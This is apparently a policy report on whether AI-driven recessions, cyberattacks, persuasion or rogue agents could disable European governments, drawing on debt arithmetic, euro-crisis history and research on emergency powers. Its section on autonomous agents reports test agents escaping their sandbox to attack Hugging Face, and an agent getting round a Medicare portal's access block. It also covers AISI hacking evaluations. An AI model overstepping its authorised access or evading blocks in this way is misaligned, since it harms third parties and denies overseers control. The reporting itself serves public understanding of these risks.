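The country then loses wages worth 2.5% of GDP. The government loses 1% of GDP in revenue and pays out another 1.5% in benefits, so its budget worsens by 2.5% of GDP. If employers keep all the money they save and pay 25% tax on it, the government gets back about 0.6% of GDP. If they pass half of the savings on to an American AI company that pays no tax in the country, it gets back about 0.3%. The effect on the budget depends partly on where the profits go, but more on how quickly people find new work.

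European governments have coped with bigger gaps. In 2020 the pandemic widened the euro area's deficit by more than six percentage points. But most people expected to return to work within months, and the ECB was buying government bonds on a huge scale. An AI shock of the same size would frighten investors more if they believed the jobs were gone for good.

### When debt grows faster than the economy

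Whether a gap like this becomes dangerous depends on the debt a country already has. Interest makes the debt grow by a rate r each year, while nominal growth (real growth plus inflation) makes the economy grow by a rate g. If r is higher than g, debt rises as a share of GDP unless the government runs a primary surplus, meaning that its revenue exceeds its spending before interest. The surplus that keeps debt steady is

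(r − g) / (1 + g) × debt as a share of GDP.

France, the euro area's second-largest economy, is the most worrying current case. *Frankreich-Anleihen* (2026), a series of articles by the German financial site Aktiencheck, puts French public debt at €3.6 trillion, or 119% of GDP, in the second quarter of 2026. The government expects a deficit of 5.4% of GDP in 2026. For 2027, it aims for a deficit of 5% and expects debt to reach 121.7% of GDP, which implies nominal growth of about 2%. Interest will cost around €91 billion in 2027, according to *Frankreich-Anleihen*, or about 2.5% of the existing debt. France pays much more on new borrowing, with ten-year bonds yielding 4.61% in early December 2026.

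| Case | Debt (% of GDP) | r | g | Primary surplus needed (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm markets, decent growth | 115 | 3.5% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Nervous markets, weak growth | 115 | 5% | 1% | 4.6 |
| France, at the average rate on its debt | 119 | 2.5% | 2% | 0.6 |
| France, if all its debt cost as much as new bonds | 119 | 4.6% | 2% | 3.0 |
| The same, with no nominal growth | 119 | 4.6% | 0% | 5.5 |

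France plans a deficit of 5% of GDP in 2027. Interest makes up about three points of that, which leaves a primary deficit of around 2%. If an AI shock added another 2% of GDP to the deficit and nominal growth stopped, French debt would rise by about seven points of GDP a year, compared with the 2.7 points the government now expects.

Higher yields take years to feed fully into a government's interest bill, because they apply only to new borrowing. France plans to sell €340 billion of bonds in 2027, a little under a tenth of its debt. If yields jumped by another two percentage points, the extra cost in the first full year would be about €7 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. A government in this position has time to react as long as investors keep buying its bonds at some price, but it can run out of money within weeks if they stop.

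France could get into serious debt trouble even without AI. Rikkert Scholten of the asset manager Robeco estimates that on current policies its debt could reach 137% of GDP by 2030, with interest costing 5% of GDP, according to Investimenti Magazine's *Titoli di Stato francesi sotto pressione* (2026).

### A debt scare without AI

In October 2026, France went through a milder version of the later steps in this chain. The yield on its ten-year bonds passed 5% for the first time since 2002, after parliament blocked the government's savings plans. UA.News' *French 10-year bonds surpass US in yield*, relaying a Guardian report, describes marches for more teachers and school repairs that turned into riots in several cities, with thousands of shops looted and nearly 2,400 people detained.

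The panic did not spread far. Italy's and Spain's borrowing costs relative to Germany's rose by less than 0.04 percentage points on the day UA.News describes. *Frankreich-Anleihen* reports that the gap between French and German yields had narrowed from roughly 1.6 percentage points in October to about 1.3 by early December. Italy was then paying only 1 point more than Germany, and Spain about half a point more. Investors were treating this as a French problem. They would have sold Italian and Spanish bonds too if they had been fleeing the euro as a whole.

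### What stopped the last euro crisis

The panic did spread between 2010 and 2012. Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed loans from other European countries and the IMF, and Spain needed help for its banks. Some of their problems were real, such as Greece's hidden deficits and Irish banks' bad property loans, but fear made them worse. Investors who expect a default sell a country's bonds, which raises its borrowing costs and makes default more likely. Savers who expect their deposits to become drachmas or lire move them to German banks. The banks they leave then run short of money, and because these banks also hold many of their government's bonds, the banks' financial problems and the government's make each other worse.

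In November 2011 the yield on Italy's ten-year bonds passed 7%, and the Greek and Italian prime ministers resigned within days of each other. In March 2012 private owners of Greek bonds had to accept a loss of more than half the bonds' face value.

The turning point came that July, when the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), under which it can buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with one to three years left to run. It would buy them from investors, not directly from the government. The country must first agree to a programme with conditions from the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund. Yields fell sharply, and the ECB has never had to buy a bond under OMT.

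The euro crisis brought down several governments, but by this report's tests for collapse it brought down no democracy, and no country gave up the euro. Greece lost about a quarter of its output and kept the currency even in the summer of 2015, when it closed its banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. A country that left would still owe much of its debt in euros, and its citizens' savings would be converted into a weaker currency. These consequences deter even angry voters from leaving, and would still do so in an AI-driven slump.

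### Would the ECB step in again?

The ECB has since added an instrument that needs no rescue programme. Under the ECB's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022), known as the TPI, it can buy bonds with one to ten years left to run, with no limit set in advance, if a country's borrowing costs rise in a disorderly way that its economic situation doesn't justify. The ECB considers four criteria:

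- The country follows EU budget rules, or at least has not failed to act on the Council's demands to cut its deficit.
- It has no severe economic imbalances, or has not failed to correct them as the Council recommended.
- Its debt is sustainable.
- It keeps the promises it made in return for EU recovery money and follows the Commission's budget recommendations.

France has been in an EU deficit procedure since July 2024, but this alone would not rule out ECB help. The ECB takes the criteria into account but is not bound by them. The criteria also give other European institutions a say, and the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, points out that they put the Commission and the Council in a stronger position to press a government to follow the budget rules.

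The TPI would be hard to apply to an AI shock, because the ECB must stop buying a country's bonds if the trouble comes from that country's own economy. If AI permanently destroyed a large part of France's tax base, and investors took fright and sold Italian bonds as well as French ones, the ECB could more easily justify buying the Italian bonds, although France would need the help more.

OMT would still be available to France, but the rescue fund behind it, the ESM, is small for such a large country. It can lend at most €500 billion, and France expects to borrow €340 billion in 2027 alone. A precautionary credit line would be enough to qualify France for OMT, so the ESM might not have to lend much. But the other euro countries would have to agree, and a French president would have to accept their conditions, possibly soon after winning an election by promising the opposite.

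Inflation also affects whether the ECB would intervene. *Frankreich-Anleihen* reports that in November 2026 Emmanuel Moulin, governor of the Banque de France, said France must bring its debt under control itself and that ECB intervention was not appropriate at the time. Euro-area inflation was then about 4%, twice the ECB's target. In a slump like the one Citrini describes, prices would probably rise too slowly or even fall. The ECB could then buy the bonds of all euro countries to push inflation back up, as it did from 2015, without having to decide whether France deserved a rescue.

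### From a slump to a revolt

How voters react to a slump seems to depend on whether banks fail. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examined 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. It compared the years after systemic banking crises with those after ordinary recessions and after severe slumps without a financial crash. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, which would take parties with 10% of the vote to about 13%. The far left did not gain to the same extent.

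Governing also became harder, as majorities shrank, more parties entered parliament and street protests increased. These effects were small or absent after ordinary recessions. *The predictability of political extremism*, the researchers' own summary published by Bruegel, reports that most of the changes fade within a decade. If this pattern holds, an AI slump that the banks survive would do much less political damage than one that spreads through loans and mortgages, as in Citrini's scenario.

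AI might affect voters differently from an ordinary recession, because automation has political effects of its own. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied robots and elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), used characteristics such as education to estimate which occupations each person would probably have had before automation, so as not to overlook people whom robots had already pushed into other work. It then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do each occupation and how fast the country was installing robots.

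People more exposed to automation tended to support the radical right more, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to immigration, worries about status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. The researchers told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that automation is only one of many causes of this political shift. Stanig suspects that weaker trade unions help explain why economic distress has pushed voters to the right.

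Industrial robots mainly replaced factory workers, whereas graduates usually gained from new technology and tended to support mainstream parties. Frontier AI threatens office work, so it could turn some graduates against those parties, though it isn't clear that laid-off office workers would vote as laid-off factory workers did. Government policy can also make a difference, since research cited by Brookings, an American think tank, finds that wages and secure contracts affect how strongly automation polarises politics. But a government in a debt crisis would have little money to subsidise wages or retrain people.

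A vote for a radical party is not a democratic breakdown, since the party may lose, join a coalition, or win and govern within the law. Such a party doesn't necessarily scare investors either. French bond yields fell in mid-November 2026, which traders attributed to pension plans that Marine Le Pen, the radical right's presidential candidate, had just presented.

### If AI makes Europe richer

AI could also make Europe's debts easier to sustain. If it raised French nominal growth from 2% to 3% while the average interest rate stayed at 2.5%, France could hold its debt steady relative to GDP with a primary deficit of 0.6% of GDP, whereas it now needs a surplus of the same size. The difference is about €35 billion a year. Higher growth would help immediately, while any rise in interest rates from demand for AI investment would affect existing debt only gradually.

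This works only if the extra output raises nominal GDP. If AI mainly makes goods and services cheaper, people are better off, but nominal growth may not rise and the debt stays as large as before. The ECB would try to prevent this by keeping inflation near 2%.

Governments also have to tax the gains from AI. Colantone told Bocconi University that companies that adopt robots tend to be successful, so they produce wealth that governments can tax and redistribute. The same could be true of European companies that use AI well. But if most of the profit goes to American suppliers, European governments would have to rely more on consumption taxes, which they can collect wherever the seller is based.

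### If the AI boom collapses

Investors could also lose faith in AI before it transforms the economy. Citadel puts American spending on AI infrastructure at about $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, so a sudden stop would hurt growth and exports, including ASML's. A small fall in AI shares, though, might help European governments by lowering their borrowing costs. *Frankreich-Anleihen* reports that when investors sold AI shares in November 2026, some of the money went into government bonds and French yields dropped slightly.

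A large AI crash would do more damage if banks and insurers had lent heavily to data centres that then stood empty. When the internet bubble burst in 2000, shareholders lost fortunes, but most banks were unharmed and the recession was mild. In 2008 the losses hit banks that had themselves borrowed heavily, and governments had to rescue them with public money. Funke and colleagues find that the far right gains most after financial crises like the one in 2008, so a debt-funded AI crash could strengthen it even if AI had replaced no workers.

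## Could cyberattacks, AI persuasion or uncontrolled agents disable a government?

Ministers could have only hours or days to respond to a cyberattack on public services, a burst of AI-generated persuasion or fakes around an election, or a group of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes. In a debt crisis, they usually have weeks or months.

A government can keep governing after losing many of its computers, as long as it can still pay people, pass orders to hospitals and police, and convince citizens that those orders come from the lawful authority. Most of these tasks can be done more slowly with cash, paper forms or radio. To disable a government, an attack therefore has to disable these fallbacks as well, or last longer than they do.

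### AI attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

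Neither network had anyone defending it, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

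Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team watched the network or fought back, and a setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

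Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many existing networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the older Astra model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. The two evaluations' results probably differ because they used different targets and definitions of "hardened".

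Safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a comparable model that anyone could download would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

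### Attacks that states have survived

In April 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. The attacks lasted about three weeks. Estonians already did most of their banking online, but the largest bank's site was down for only an hour or two at a time, and network operators kept services running inside the country by blocking traffic from abroad. The attackers jammed the systems without destroying them, so little needed rebuilding.

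The NotPetya attack of June 2017 wiped computers at Ukrainian ministries, banks and Kyiv's main airport, but the government, already at war in the east of the country, continued to govern. Hackers had hidden malicious software in an update to a popular Ukrainian tax program, and it also spread abroad. The American and British governments later identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of a vital directory offline and intact.

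A longer disruption began in Costa Rica in April 2022, when a criminal group called Conti locked the finance ministry's systems, attacked more than two dozen other public bodies and urged citizens to overthrow their government. The online tax and customs systems stayed down for about two months, so importers went back to paper and containers piled up. Six weeks after the first attack, another group attacked the social security fund, and hospitals lost access to their digital records. Costa Rica refused to pay a ransom. Its newly elected president took office on schedule during the disruption and declared a national emergency the same day.

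The best recent case in Europe is an intrusion at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The department detected it on 26 November 2026 and took several services offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out that his office was more cautious, saying only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Investigators have not said how the attackers got in, or whether people or an AI agent directed the intrusion.

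The website for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, came back after six days, but online services for pensions and disability payments were still down on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The department said it was making regular payments as normal, though Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) reports that some claimants complained of missing or late money and that 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines. The state temporarily lost these websites but mostly kept its ability to pay people, which matters far more.

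The DWP attack came during a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. These attacks exploited known weaknesses. AI gave attackers no new abilities but made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

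### Why recovery time matters more than a single breach

Suppose attackers knock out each of two essential services, such as benefit payments and hospital records, once a year at random times. If each takes six days to restore, both are down at once for a little over two hours a year on average. If each takes 60 days, as Costa Rica's tax system did, both are down at once for about ten days. Making recovery ten times slower makes the overlap a hundred times longer. Ten times as many attacks on each service would also make it roughly a hundred times longer.

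AI could make attacks more frequent, because automated attacks are cheaper and can run continuously. It could also slow recovery, because more organisations would need the same few specialists in the same week. Defenders can use AI too, to find flaws before attackers do and to repair systems faster. But the NCSC expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large share that are more vulnerable. Governments run many old systems that could easily end up in the more vulnerable group.

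The calculation treats failures as independent, which is too optimistic. NotPetya reached thousands of organisations because they used the same tax program. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in one day. Essential services also depend on each other, since banks need telecoms and telecoms need electricity. Fallbacks are also limited. A hospital generator needs more fuel after a few days, and staff can't process millions of pension payments by hand.

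A cyberattack could therefore stop a European state from governing if it cut off electricity, telecoms and payments across most of the country for longer than the reserves lasted. None of the attacks above came close to doing this. Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity on 28 April 2025, in a blackout that was not caused by hackers, and most people had power again by the next morning. A country can survive an almost total blackout if engineers can restore power within a day. Repeated attacks that undid their repairs would be much more dangerous.

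Several failures at once can also mislead a government about their cause. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible, but said he was 98% certain the outages weren't cyberattacks. Investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. If tensions had been higher, a government might have retaliated against someone who wasn't responsible.

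### How persuasive is AI?

AI persuasion could disable a government without a cyberattack, but changing votes would not be enough. A party that wins an election with misleading arguments can still form a lawful government. The danger is much greater if millions of people refuse to accept the result, or if no institution can credibly say who won.

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further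 each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control chat did.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| Frontier AI models | about 13.9 |

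The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

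In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI raised them by 21 pence. This shows that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, at least when little money is at stake.

But in the follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people who answered again, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid participants, who chatted for a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from voters, especially those who dislike politics.

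### From experiments to elections

Suppose a campaign gets one voter in ten into such a conversation and, generously, that each point of attitude change makes one in a hundred of those voters switch from one candidate to the other. If the effect has faded to 1.9 points by election day, the campaign moves roughly 0.2% of the vote and changes the margin by roughly 0.4 points. If the conversations take place on the eve of the election and have their full effect of 12.9 points, the margin changes by roughly 2.6 points. That could decide a close race but not an ordinary one, and rival campaigns could use the same AI.

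Field evidence suggests that even this is too high. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on whom people choose in a general election. Voters in such elections mostly know which party they prefer, and they also hear from the other side. None of the experiments used conversational AI, so they can't rule out a larger effect from it.

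There is similarly little evidence that fabricated content has decided elections. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and no evidence that they changed a result. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the election, when the media were legally barred from covering the campaign. His party lost by about five points, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the defeat.

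A fake could do more damage during a cyberattack. If official websites and phone lines were down, a forged video of a minister telling people to withdraw their savings would be hard to refute quickly. The government would then have to reach people mainly through broadcasters and local officials, and it would be completely unable to reach the public only if those failed too.

### Romania annuls an election

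Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and then confirmed the result on 2 December.

Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports. They described a coordinated TikTok campaign that involved paid influencers, thousands of accounts that suddenly became active shortly before the vote, and one supporter who had spent around $381,000 promoting Georgescu. They also described tens of thousands of attempted cyberattacks on election systems and compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

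The interference damaged the election because voters could not see who was paying for what they watched. But the documents offered little public proof that Russia had directed the campaign, and nobody could say how many votes it had changed. Romanian journalists later reported that the mainstream National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. Elena Lasconi had taken second place, and with it a spot in the runoff, by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even a small effect could have changed the result. The narrow margin was an argument for annulling the election, but also a reason why Lasconi, who lost her place in the runoff, condemned the decision.

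The annulment caused problems of its own. The court had reversed itself within four days, relying largely on intelligence that voters could not check. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Iohannis stayed on after his term ended and resigned in February 2025 when parliament moved to suspend him. In March the authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which gave his supporters another reason to think that the state had stolen the presidency from them.

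Still, Romania held the repeat election in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who had promised to give Georgescu a role in government, won the first round with 41%. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff with just under 54%. Simion claimed victory, then conceded, and then asked the court to annul this result too, but it refused. V-Dem lists Romania among democracies in decline but has not downgraded it to an autocracy.

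Paid influencers and coordinated accounts carried out most of the campaign in Romania, and AI played at most a minor part. Convincing AI accounts could make such a campaign cheaper and harder to trace, leaving a court with even less evidence to show the public. This could disable a state only if the courts, the election authorities and the losing side all failed to settle who governs, probably more than once. Romania had an acting president and a working government throughout.

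### When agents act on their own

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. The agents exposed some private data, but OpenAI said services stayed available.

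Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed the unusual activity on 19 July and publicly accepted responsibility two days later, IBTimes UK reports. So for about six days after the attack ended, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done.

The Australian government waited much longer. In June, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. When a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the data, the agent got around the restriction. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament.

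| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirms the flaw, alerts the national cyber agency and switches the portal off | 88 |
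| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Governments know about most of these incidents only because OpenAI searched its records and chose to tell them.

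Services Australia's managers switched off their own portal within hours of confirming the flaw, but they had no authority over the agent or OpenAI's records. Albanese ordered a review of whether anyone had broken the law, and his government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents.

Other agents have been involved in similar incidents. OpenAI confirmed incidents on the websites of the US Education and Commerce Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *More rogue AI attacks reported* (Gibson, 2026). AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, about 40 agents in a private company's experiment probed Epoch AI's website for confidential data, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

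These incidents fell far short of a national emergency. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agents were trying to get better test scores or answers to research questions. They ran on their developer's computers, so the developer could stop them.

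To disable a government, agents would have to get into systems that people need every day, keep running after their developer tried to stop them, and return faster than technicians could remove them. In September 2026, while arguing for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the known incidents shows agents surviving on that scale, but they do show that agents can work together without permission and may go unnoticed for weeks.

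European governments would have somewhat more formal authority than Australia had. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it lets the European Commission order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It is less clear how far these rules apply to an unreleased prototype on American servers, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If the developer could not or would not stop its agents, a European government could still disconnect the affected systems at home, but this would shut down the services it was trying to protect.

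## Do emergencies end democracies, and would AI change that?

A government that had to disconnect networks or ration computing capacity during an AI-driven crisis would probably do so under emergency powers. If its leaders kept those powers or used them against opponents, the response could harm democracy more than the crisis did.

### Democracies under emergency rule

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the figure depends on how the researchers set up the analysis. Both figures are relative, so a democracy with a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year would have about a 3.5% chance under a state of emergency, using the 75% figure.

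In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), Lührmann and Rooney report 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown. When a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, 86% of the democracies eventually collapsed.

These figures can't show that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a violent crisis can damage democracy whether or not the government declares one. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. Türkiye fits both descriptions. Its democracy had been declining for years before the failed coup of 2016, after which President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

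Natural disasters help show whether emergencies cause democratic decline or are a symptom of it, because leaders can't create them. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found no democratic decline after emergencies declared over natural disasters, but did find decline after those declared over man-made events at home. Courts and opposition parties that could supervise the government limited the abuse. Declaring an emergency therefore doesn't seem to ruin an established democracy by itself. But an AI-driven crisis would be man-made and would often give the government somebody to blame.

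### Do emergency powers save lives?

The usual argument for emergency powers is that they let governments act fast enough to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this on natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on how much the executive may do in an emergency, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. A separate score measured how easily the executive can declare an emergency.

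More people died in disasters where the constitution granted wider emergency powers, even after the researchers adjusted for national income and the number of people affected. In their main estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in those powers is associated with about 16% more deaths, mostly because of the power to suspend rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had actually declared an emergency, which counts against their explanation. The constitutions may partly reflect something else about these countries, such as a long history of heavy-handed government.

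Governments can also avoid formally declaring an emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) counts 99 governments, about half of the world's total, that had declared one over Covid-19 by 10 May 2020. Without a formal declaration, Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees, and India's government locked down the country by decree without involving parliament. Governments that do declare an emergency also break the rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, and finds that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions.

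Emergency powers may not be the main danger. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in an American law review, tentatively concludes that terrorism is more likely to weaken democracy by helping the state build up its means of repression and by encouraging populist politics. Expanded means of repression can outlast an emergency, as they did in France. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the state of emergency six times. It ended in November 2017, after parliament had moved several of the police powers into ordinary law.

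An AI-driven crisis could be especially hard to end. Everyone can see when a flood is over. But if criminals have a copy of a dangerous model, or nobody is sure that technicians have removed every hostile agent, a government can claim for years that the threat continues, perhaps citing intelligence it won't publish. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* attributes long emergencies mainly to constitutional design, because constitutions regulate how emergencies begin in much more detail than how they must end.

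### Which democracies survived the Depression?

European democracies faced their most severe test between the world wars. Democracy failed in Italy in 1922 and in Poland, Portugal and Lithuania in 1926, before the Great Depression began. Germany and Austria followed in 1933, Estonia and Latvia in 1934, and Greece in 1936. But democracy survived the Depression in Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Ireland, Scandinavia, Finland and Czechoslovakia. Democracy in France and Czechoslovakia ended only with German aggression.

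During the Depression, industrial production fell by roughly 40% in Germany and by slightly more in the United States, where democracy was never close to collapse, so the depth of the slump doesn't explain why some democracies fell and others survived. Cornell, Møller and Skaaning conclude in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* that the crises of the 1920s and 1930s destroyed only new and fragile democracies. Their book *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* attributes democracies' strength to having had time to take root and to a dense network of associations, such as unions, cooperatives and clubs. In countries with both, the quality of democracy even improved during the 1930s, according to Democracy Digest's *Democratic resilience*.

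Finland and Czechoslovakia were new democracies, so their survival suggests that associations can partly make up for a lack of experience. But Germany's democracy fell even though the country had many clubs and societies. The political scientist Sheri Berman argued in 1997 that the Nazis recruited through these groups because the mainstream parties had lost touch with their members. Associations may therefore protect democracy only when they are connected to parties that support it.

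### How Article 48 emptied the Weimar Republic

Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 let the president take whatever measures were necessary when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights. Parliament, the Reichstag, could demand that he revoke any measure. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than a hundred times, including during the uprisings of 1923, and the republic survived.

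In July 1930, the Reichstag's power to revoke emergency decrees failed to restrain the German president. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. After the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

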